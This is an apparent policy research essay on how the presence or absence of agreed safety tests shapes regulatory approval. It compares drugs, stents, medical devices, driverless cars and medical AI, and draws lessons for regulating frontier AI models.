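Cancer prevention is the extreme case, because a trial has to wait for healthy people to fall ill. When the study appeared, the FDA had approved only six drugs to prevent cancer, and all six had relied on either a surrogate or publicly funded trials. The makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for example, could show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, without waiting for cancer to develop.

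The lack of a quick test for some treatments could even shorten average approval times, because only projects with a quick test reach an application. A regulator could therefore appear fast while whole kinds of treatment go untried.

Companies have little incentive to develop the missing test themselves, since their competitors could use it too. Regulators approved many heart drugs because trials showed that they lowered blood pressure or cholesterol. The evidence linking both to heart disease came from the Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades.

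### The same stents under two sets of rules

Europe and the US long applied different tests to the same devices. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used this difference to study stents sold between 2004 and 2013. To sell a stent in Europe, a maker had to satisfy a private certifier that the device was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also required proof of effectiveness, usually from a large randomised trial. Typical US testing involved 1,313 patients and took 28 months, compared with 280 patients and 19 months in Europe.

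The stricter test delayed release and reduced choice. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the US an average of 10 months later, and drug-eluting ones 17 months later. European doctors could choose from an average of 39 products, compared with 11 for US doctors. About four-fifths of the European products never reached the US, although those products made up only 23 percent of the stents European doctors used.

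The extra testing also changed which stents doctors used. While a stent was going through US trials, European doctors could already use it and follow the results as they came out. Over two years their use of such stents grew about 2.7 times, relative to the number of patients they examined but did not give a stent. Use of other stents grew about 1.6 times. Doctors' choices among the stents in US trials also became more stable, as they would if the trials were resolving doubts about quality. Johnson & Johnson bought a stent called CoStar because early evidence was promising, but CoStar's European sales fell sharply when the full trial showed that it was less effective than existing stents.

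A demanding test can delay a product's first sale and still lead to wider use afterwards. Grennan and Town estimated that US testing requirements for stents were statistically indistinguishable from those that would have produced the most total benefit. They estimated that at least six more months of testing in Europe would have increased total benefit there by 5 to 8 percent.

European doctors learned almost nothing about a stent's quality from years of ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked particular stents to patients' outcomes. This counts against the argument that early release produces the evidence regulators need. Grennan and Town calculated that the total benefit would rise by 19 percent if monitoring after sale were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra.

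Both markets had agreed rules throughout, so the 10-month delay measures the effect of a stricter test, not of having no test.

### Clarifying a requirement and removing it

Suppose ten companies each have a new device, and eight of the devices would pass a sensible test. If the regulator demands proof but has not said what it will accept, all ten may wait. Publishing the test lets the eight good devices through sooner and still stops the other two. Abolishing the requirement lets all ten through and also attracts companies that could not have afforded even a clear test.

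In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied what happens when the FDA relaxes a requirement. The agency puts devices in three risk classes. Makers of Class III devices generally need clinical trials, makers of Class II devices usually show that their product is similar to one already on sale, and makers of Class I devices mostly just register. Rogers compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move.

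In Rogers's 2025 revision, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 percent after devices moved from Class III to Class II, and the number of companies entering the device business for the first time rose by 600 percent. Moving from Class II to Class I had a modest effect on patents but increased new entrants by 72 percent. The 2023 version put that last figure at 200 percent, so the exact sizes of the effects are somewhat uncertain.

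Serious injuries and deaths did not clearly rise after the first kind of move, and they fell after the second. Rogers attributes the fall partly to companies losing some protection from lawsuits that Class II clearance had given them, which gave them more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved most at larger companies, which are less able to escape big claims through bankruptcy. Rogers found no change in safety after a later round of changes, when the protection had already gone.

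These figures do not estimate the effect of a missing metric, because the companies that entered the market quickly were responding to lower costs as well as to less uncertainty. The FDA had also chosen established devices whose risks were fairly well known after years of use, so it dropped the requirement after the evidence already existed. For soft contact lenses, the process took the agency about ten years, largely because the data it needed were in manufacturers' confidential applications and it could not readily use them to justify a change.

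The best-known dispute of this kind concerns a 1962 law in which Congress required the FDA to approve each new drug before it was sold and required companies to prove that the drug worked. Under the previous law, from 1938, a company could start selling a new drug after a waiting period unless the government objected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the flow of new drugs, from about 42 a year to about 16, without making them noticeably more effective. Other critics complained of a "drug lag" in which British patients got new medicines before Americans.

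Defenders of the 1962 law pointed out that the number of new drugs had been falling since the late 1950s. Carpenter and colleagues later replied that strict approval makes doctors and patients trust new products and so encourages companies to develop them. The behaviour of European doctors towards stents in US trials fits that argument, though it does not show that the law did more good than harm.

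Peltzman's figures cannot separate the effect of the new requirement from the effect of confusion about how to meet it. The law called for "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but the FDA did not define these in its regulations until 1970, the last year of Peltzman's data. Some of the lost drugs may therefore have been lost because the wording was vague.

### Antibiotics and a comparison that stopped working

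In Stern's cases an approval test became clearer. With antibiotics, regulators and companies had a test and then lost confidence in it.

It is usually unethical to leave a seriously infected patient untreated, so companies compare a new antibiotic with an old one. In a non-inferiority trial, the company must show that its drug is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. If the old drug cures 85 percent of patients and the margin is 10 percentage points, the trial must rule out a cure rate below 75 percent for the new drug. The comparison makes sense only if the old drug is much better than no treatment. Many sinus infections clear up on their own. If 80 percent of patients would have recovered without treatment, a drug that cured 76 percent could pass the trial despite being worse than no drug.

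The FDA approved the antibiotic telithromycin in 2004 on the basis of non-inferiority trials. Reports of severe liver damage followed, and in 2007 the agency withdrew its approval for sinusitis and bronchitis but kept it for pneumonia. That year it also proposed that companies stop relying on non-inferiority trials for several infections that often clear up untreated. For pneumonia and serious skin infections, the agency and its advisers had to estimate the benefit of antibiotics from studies done in the 1930s and 1940s, when doctors were first using them.

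The dispute over trials affected dalbavancin, a drug for skin infections. Its maker first applied for approval in late 2004. Pfizer, which had since acquired the drug, withdrew the application in 2008 to run another trial. In 2013 the FDA published final guidelines for skin infections with a new measure, whether the infected area had shrunk by at least 20 percent within two to three days. The agency approved dalbavancin in May 2014 and two other skin infection drugs within the next three months. Dalbavancin had changed owners twice by then, so the dispute probably caused only part of the delay of more than nine years.

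Approvals of new antibiotics had been falling since the 1980s, mainly because the drugs make little money, so the dispute does not explain the general shortage. Patients take antibiotics for only a few days, and doctors hold the best new ones in reserve. Achaogen met a clear test and won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018, but it had too few customers and went bankrupt in 2019.

### Aducanumab and a disputed surrogate

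Budish and colleagues explain that since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. In 2013 two FDA officials discussed accepting new surrogates for early Alzheimer's disease, and the editorial board of *The New York Times* sharply criticised the idea.

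The disagreement became acute over aducanumab, a Biogen drug that clears clumps of the protein amyloid from the brain. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. Fuller data from one trial then showed that patients on the highest dose had declined 22 percent more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven said no and one was uncertain.

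In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, on the ground that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not put that question to a vote. It gave Biogen until 2030 to finish a trial to confirm the benefit. If the FDA had not accepted amyloid removal as a surrogate, it would probably have had to reject the drug or ask for another large trial first, so accepting a weak metric brought approval forward by years.

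Very few patients took the drug. Three of the advisers resigned in protest, and the European Medicines Agency's experts recommended against approval. In 2022 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up on the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so no one properly established whether the drug worked. The regulator had accepted the metric, but many of the independent experts had not, and neither had Medicare, which would have paid for most of the treatment.

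The surrogate may have had some value. In 2023 the FDA gave full approval to lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, after a trial found that it slowed decline by 27 percent over 18 months. That supports the idea that removing amyloid can help a little. But it does not show whether aducanumab would have helped, because a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another that has different side effects or acts on the disease differently.

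### Delays under Europe's newer rules

Europe has since made its device rules stricter, and the wait for certification has lengthened. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026), a review of the evidence on the regulation that the EU adopted in 2017, reports a median of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate for medical devices. It also cites surveys in which manufacturers say they are moving first approvals and launches out of the EU, whereas companies were launching in Europe first when Grennan and Town studied stents.

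Unclear tests are only one possible cause. The regulation has also raised the cost of evidence and strained the capacity of the private certifiers. The European Commission's evaluation found that the assessments were too complex and costly, and that member states applied the requirements inconsistently. Only the inconsistency is clearly a failure to agree on a metric, because companies could not count on everyone reading the rules the same way, even though the rules had been in writing for years.

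From February 2027, certifiers will have to meet binding time limits for each stage of an assessment and publish how long their assessments take and what they cost. The Commission has also proposed simplifying the regulation. Time limits should help if the problem is a slow queue, but if certifiers still disagree about what counts as enough evidence, they might only refuse applications sooner.

### What carries over to AI

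The size of these effects will not transfer directly to AI. A new kind of high-risk device has the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years, so an extra 7.2 months in approval equals about 16 percent of that period. An AI company may replace a frontier model within months. If a regulator had to approve each model and took 7.2 months longer because it had no settled test, the model could be out of date before it was approved.

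Approval times for AI would depend heavily on whether the regulator treated each new version as a new kind of product. In Stern's data, the first device in a new product code took longer to get approved even when the technology was familiar, and an AI developer could face that delay with every release. The regulator could instead treat a new version as a follower and ask only about the changes. This would be quicker, but it would assume that the new version behaves much like the old one, which is reasonable for a stent with a slightly different shape but riskier for a model that has gained new abilities.

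Guidelines would also have to stay useful after the products they were based on are replaced. The FDA issued its guidelines for drug-eluting stents six years after the first application, when it had several similar devices to learn from. On that timetable, guidelines written around one AI model would appear several generations too late. A test that stays relevant across versions, such as one of whether a model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, would be more useful than a test designed around how a particular model works.

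Most AI evaluations resemble surrogate endpoints, because they are quick measurements in a test setting that are supposed to predict harm in real use. Doctors could check remission against survival in many groups of leukaemia patients over many years. AI researchers have much less time to compare a model's test results with the harm it causes, and for rare harms they may have no cases at all. If regulators accept an evaluation before anyone has made that comparison, they could approve a model quickly but leave independent experts unconvinced, as happened with aducanumab.

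The device studies also give little reason to expect that wide use will automatically reveal how safe an AI system is. European hospitals implanted stents for years without learning much about which ones were better, because nobody collected the results in a usable form. AI companies can record far more about how people use their products, but the harm may happen elsewhere, for example to the victim of a fraud that a model helped to plan, and somebody would have to link that harm to the companies' records.

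Rogers's results are the easiest to misapply to AI. The FDA relaxed its rules for devices with long safety records, in a country where injured patients could sue the manufacturer. A new frontier model has no such record, and the people it harms may find it hard to prove which company was responsible. The results are therefore weak evidence that lawsuits would keep AI companies careful without prior approval.

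## Automated vehicles: countries that require approval compared with those that do not

Driverless cars allow a comparison that was not possible in the drug and device studies, because companies have developed much the same technology under US rules, which require no federal approval of driving software, and under European rules, which do require approval. For most of that time, neither the US nor Europe had an agreed way to measure whether such a car was safe enough.

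The US got driverless services early and on a large scale. Waymo opened a service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was operating in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). European companies and their partners have run trials and small services, but none as large as Waymo's service in a single large city. Approval rules probably explain part of the difference, although development costs and slow technical progress held companies back in both the US and Europe.

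### Why test driving could not supply a metric in time

Testing a driverless car by counting deaths takes a lot of driving, because deaths are rare. The US had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, covered only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

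Suppose a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any one mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a fatal failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no worse than F needs a distance so long that a car with that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it without a death. When F is very small, the distance is

n = −ln(1 − confidence) / F

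n = −ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years if nobody died. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

Proving that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If they really had 20 percent fewer deaths per mile, a test of 5 billion miles would have only an even chance of showing it with 95 percent confidence. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and minor crashes are more common, so they need less driving:

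| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to match that rate | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A regulator could therefore have asked for an injury rate instead. Injuries would then have been a surrogate endpoint for deaths, with the same weakness as surrogates in medicine. Software might avoid the ordinary collisions that injure people and still fail disastrously in rare situations.

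The waiting times also depend on fleet size. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, asked why the calculation assumes only 100 cars. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent takes 8.8 billion miles, which 100 cars would take 400 years to drive. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each on the road for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would take 14 years. But putting 100,000 driverless cars on public roads is already a wide deployment, so the evidence would arrive long after the decision it was meant to inform. The software would also change many times in those 14 years, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

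### Permits in the US and type approval in Europe

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sets standards for brakes, lights and other equipment, and manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply. No federal standard covers how well a car's software drives. A company can therefore fit a driverless system to an ordinary car without the agency's approval, but the agency can seek a recall if it finds a defect.

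US states decide who may operate automated vehicles on their roads. Arizona asked for little more than a written assurance that the cars could obey traffic law, while California required permits for testing and for commercial service. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. That order is consistent with permits slowing deployment, but San Francisco is also a harder place to drive. Waymo estimates that on the streets it uses, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A company would probably have started in Phoenix even if California had not required permits.

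The permits did not keep California behind for long. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 500 in Phoenix by September 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month. California's regulators allowed this without first setting a maximum crash rate. Prior approval without an agreed threshold can move fairly quickly if the authority is willing to rely on its own judgement.

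China, where city governments license driverless services, is another example. Baidu received its first permits for fully driverless paid rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. By late October 2025, it was giving about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week.

The EU requires type approval, in which a national authority checks a vehicle design against common rules before the maker can sell the vehicle. Since 2022 the rules have included a procedure for driverless vehicles, limited to 1,500 registrations of each type a year, according to a draft regulation on Europalov, a Norwegian site about EU law. In March 2026 the European Commission lifted the limit for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

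The limit of 1,500 vehicles a year cannot alone explain why Europe had no service like San Francisco's, because a fleet of 1,200 cars would have fitted under it. The limit may still have discouraged investment, since a company that expects to recover billions in development costs from hundreds of thousands of vehicles has less reason to enter such a small market.

Britain's Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The Act calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government then had to turn that phrase into rules companies could follow, and it planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it announced that small commercial pilots without a safety driver could begin in spring 2026. More than three years will have passed between the law and a full approval system,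 though some of that time is going to ordinary work such as licensing operators and setting up accident investigations.

The United Nations body that writes common vehicle rules took even longer. It adopted its first rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, after roughly ten years of work, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. The rules have two versions, one for countries such as the US, where makers certify their own vehicles, and one for countries with type approval. Under a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the type-approval version will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object, so it was not yet in force in December 2026.

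Those ten years show how long it can take to agree on evidence, but they do not measure a delay in deployment, because for much of the decade nobody had a finished driverless car to submit.

### What regulators and companies used instead of one number

After ten years, the UN rules contain no maximum death rate. They rely more on a company's safety management, a safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a drafting group co-chair's session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a company might claim that its car can avoid pedestrians at night in Phoenix, and support the claim with sensor tests, simulations and driving records. An assessor can then challenge any step of the argument.

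The threshold is stated in words: the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In May 2026, weeks before the vote, Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it had interpreted that standard. The proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), accepts that companies may use different approaches. One could compare its software with a model of a human driver, while another could list the behaviour expected of a good driver and test for that. Two cars could then meet the same standard with evidence that is hard to compare.

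The US has gone less far. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA opened a consultation in July 2026 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, and it will accept comments until July 2027.

Waymo, meanwhile, had to decide for itself when its cars were ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria the company uses before releasing new software or hardware. "Absence of unreasonable risk" is the car industry's usual definition of safety, and it allows some risk to remain.

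Several of the criteria measure driving. For collision avoidance, Waymo tests the software in situations that other road users create, such as a car pulling out in front of it, and compares the result with a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard, a stricter benchmark than the average driver. Another criterion combines real collisions and near misses with simulations to predict how often the cars will have crashes of each severity. Others cover traffic law, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often cars stop where they shouldn't. Other criteria concern the company's procedures, such as whether engineers have dealt with every known hazard above a set level of risk.

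The specialists in charge of each method then use the results to report on the release, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. No fixed formula combines the twelve criteria. The board can approve a release with limits, such as by introducing it gradually, restricting it to certain weather or capping the miles the fleet may drive. This is a form of staged release, in which a company widens access as evidence comes in.

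Favarò and colleagues report that, under this process, a single event has blocked an entire deployment. But they give no numerical targets, and they write that industry and regulators still need to agree on minimum benchmarks. Five years after Waymo began carrying the public without drivers, its safety staff did not think an agreed metric existed. The company had gone ahead with a private metric, and outsiders could not judge how strict it was.

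### Waymo's crash record

Once Waymo's cars were in service, their crashes provided the evidence that test driving could not. By June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA with police records of human crashes in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

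| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

In the last row, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. They had 97 percent fewer single-vehicle injury crashes and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The reduction is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, at 48 percent, probably because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind.

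These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can check them because Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes. IIHS independently analyzed about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

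The two analyses give different results for some cities. In San Francisco, Waymo finds a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes, its largest for any city, while IIHS finds only a 35 percent reduction in police-reportable crashes, compared with 76 percent in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo finds 84 percent fewer injury crashes, while IIHS finds 4 percent more police-reportable crashes, though from a small sample. The analyses cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may partly explain the gap between cities. A regulator would have to choose which outcome to count before setting a threshold.

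There are other reasons for caution. Analysts quoted in Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the cities has much snow. The cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large, and airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but when the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles with those for recent models only, Waymo still had 90 percent fewer injury claims. The totals also combine many versions of the software, so they are only indirect evidence about the newest release.

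Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about fatal crashes. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. If Waymo's true death rate were 80 percent below the 2013 national average, a test of 578 million miles that allowed two deaths would have about an 87 percent chance of showing that the rate was no worse than that average. Companies can therefore demonstrate the safety of very safe cars much sooner than that of slightly safer ones, but still only after years of public use.

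The same evidence does not exist for other companies. Operators must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all reporting companies, but this comparison cannot show how often each company crashes. IIHS concluded that the federal system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. After six years of public service, a usable metric existed for only one company, mainly because it chose to publish its data.

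### Driver assistance and the responsible human

Tesla, by contrast, sold driver-assistance software to ordinary customers across the US without first having to show that the software could drive safely. In 2015 the company released Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver watches the road. A later product, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also handles city streets. Both are driver assistance because a human must stay ready to take over at any moment.

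Europe also requires approval for driver assistance, but that approval is for a car with a supervising driver. The EU allowed approval of such cars in unlimited numbers, according to a regulation on EUR-Lex, its legal database, but limited driverless types to 1,500 registrations a year. The UN's 2026 rules don't cover assistance systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

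It is reasonable to treat the two differently because an attentive driver catches mistakes. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver corrects 99 percent of them. That leaves one uncorrected error every million miles. If the driver grows bored and corrects only 90 percent, there is one every 100,000 miles, even though the software has not changed. IIHS warns of this problem because monotony tires people and many drivers trust these systems too much. A useful safety metric would have to measure the driver and the software together, and nobody had to provide one before sale.

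The consequences took years to document. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. In April 2024 NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system appeared to have played a role. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019, although the driver had admitted to being distracted. Outsiders cannot tell from these cases whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they cannot compare its crash rate with that of human drivers on the same roads, as they can for Waymo.

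Tesla was much more cautious about deploying its software without a driver. It had already sold closely related software to a very large number of drivers when it began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, but it started with a small number of cars and an employee in the passenger seat. Legal responsibility was not the only reason for the slower start, because driverless operation also needs more reliable software. Still, the contrast suggests that who is legally responsible for a crash affects the speed of deployment as much as whether a safety metric exists.

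### Technology, money and the Cruise accident

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and opened a driverless ride service to the public eleven years later. No federal agency had to approve the software, and Arizona was eager to have the cars, so approval rules cannot explain most of that wait. The company may have taken some of that time to satisfy itself that the cars were safe, but that is hard to separate from the cars not yet being safe.

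Funding also affected deployment. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in October 2022. General Motors (GM) stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and cost of expanding the business.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country.

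The accident does not explain the industry's pace, because Waymo kept operating in the same city under the same regulators. An agreed metric probably would not have saved Cruise, since no crash rate could have answered the complaint that the company had misled the state. A good crash rate might have helped it argue that the accident was exceptional, but IIHS could not calculate Cruise's rate because the company did not publish its miles.

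The Origin, a vehicle that GM and Cruise designed without a steering wheel or pedals, is a stronger example of regulatory delay. US standards were written for cars that have them, so in 2022 GM asked NHTSA for an exemption, which put the burden of proof on the company. The agency had still not decided when GM shelved the vehicle in July 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty and the lower cost of using a conventional car. Even where makers certify their own vehicles, a new design can need prior approval if existing standards do not fit it.

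The rules probably explain only part of the gap between the US and Europe, because Waymo and Cruise were American companies and would probably have started near home anyway. If we take San Francisco in 2022 as the first sign that the technology could cope with a dense, difficult city, European approval rules could account for at most about four years of delay by late 2026. The delay they caused is probably shorter than that, and the part due to a missing metric shorter still.

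### How safe is safe enough

In 2017 Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, compared releasing automated vehicles when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In most of the scenarios they modelled, the earlier release saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Earlier release means the cars start preventing deaths sooner, and they may also improve faster once they are in use. Waymo cites the finding in response to people who want it to wait.

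The case for early release assumes that somebody knows the cars are 10 percent safer. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 51 billion miles as the driving needed to show a 10 percent improvement in the death rate with 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of success. A regulator who accepted the case would have to act on weaker evidence and might mistakenly approve cars that are 10 percent worse. Early release is easier to defend when a company starts with a few cars and the regulator can stop the release quickly.

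Koopman, the safety engineer, objects that a lower average can hide harm that people would not accept. Suppose human driving kills 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians in a city, and automated cars would kill 40 of each. Total deaths would fall by a fifth, but twice as many pedestrians would die, many of whom never chose to use the technology. Koopman also argues that a good average should not excuse a car that drives negligently in a particular situation, any more than a good record excuses a human driver who runs a red light.

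Waymo's figures largely settle the first worry for its own cars, whose injury crashes with pedestrians are 93 percent below the human benchmark and with cyclists 86 percent below. The second is harder to settle with averages. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Nobody had reported an injury from those incidents, so they barely affected the crash rate, but most parents would still want the software fixed.

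People also disagree about which human drivers automated cars should be compared with. Streetsblog USA considers the average driver far too low a standard. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public has expected automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting how many people human drivers kill.

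The choice of benchmark affects how much testing is needed. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol plays a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes in the US. If excluding those crashes lowered the benchmark by the same 41 percent, the distance required for the zero-death test would rise from 275 million miles to about 466 million. A "careful and competent" driver is presumably sober, so the British standard requires a vehicle to be safer than the average driver, but the Act does not specify by how much.

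## Medical AI: cleared devices compared with products that need no clearance

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI. According to the government, none of them used generative AI, which writes text or creates images. Yet OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. ChatGPT needed no clearance because OpenAI does not offer it as a way to diagnose or treat disease. Medicine allows a closer comparison than driverless cars do because similar AI faces different rules within one country.

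In the US, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law exempted software for hospital administration, general wellness and record-keeping. It also exempted some software that advises doctors, if the doctors can check the reasons for the advice themselves.

A company can sometimes stay outside the device rules by changing what it claims its product does, with little change to the AI. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that turns users' readings into wellness recommendations. The company said the feature needed no FDA submission, according to MedTech Dive. An app that used the same readings to set insulin doses would need one.

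### Image readers and the test they have to pass

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, the route for products similar to one already on sale. This route works well for software that reads medical images, because specialists can judge its answers right or wrong. Suppose a company has 1,000 old chest X-rays, and specialists agree that 100 of them show a collapsed lung. If the software flags 92 of those 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, its sensitivity is 92 percent and its specificity is 95 percent. The FDA can compare those figures with the earlier product's, and the company can run the test without putting a patient at risk.

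Cleared devices can use quite new AI. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced clearance for software that finds and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). The software uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, but its output is narrow enough to check against known answers.

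When no similar product exists, the FDA can authorise the first one through a separate route and set conditions for those that follow. In 2018 it used this route to authorise IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. The maker had set a clear metric before a trial with 900 patients, requiring at least 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity. The software scored about 87 and 91 percent.

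The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after the September 4, 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs, a software company. About 76 percent of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* calculated that 96 percent of the 1,247 devices in an earlier edition had come through 510(k) clearance. AI devices are thus concentrated where a test and an earlier product exist. This fits the idea that metrics speed approval, but hospitals also hold millions of stored images with diagnoses attached, which makes image-reading devices easier to build.

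Accuracy on old images is a surrogate endpoint, and companies seldom check it against what happens to patients. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 authorised AI devices, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated three on outcomes such as death or readmission. Trials can provide better evidence, but they take years. A Swedish trial that began in 2021 randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Its researchers could not report until 2026 that the AI group had no more cancers appearing between screenings than the other group. If the FDA had required that kind of evidence for every AI device that reads images, far fewer would be on sale.

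### Why language models do not fit

Software that analyzes X-rays may check one kind of image for one condition. A language model that advises patients may receive any question, in any wording, and a conversation may move from diet to chest pain. Two different replies can both be acceptable, and a reply can be accurate in every sentence but leave out the advice to call an ambulance. The FDA has acknowledged that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test. If a device maker builds on another company's model, that company may also change the model after testing.

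Whether the FDA has authorised any such product depends on what counts as one. In September 2026 a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device. But UpDoc describes its app, which helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. *K253281 UpDoc*, an entry in a database of clearances, shows that the FDA cleared the app in December 2025 after 85 days.

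Both descriptions fit because the app has two parts. A language model talks with the patient, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan the patient's doctor has set, as the law firm Steptoe explains. The FDA compared the app with an existing insulin dosing product and classified it as a drug dose calculator. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks clinical studies as "not applicable", relies on software documentation and tests of whether people could use the app safely, and does not mention a language model. It also requires later changes to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. UpDoc got a language model to patients quickly by keeping it out of the dosing decision, where it would have needed a new metric.

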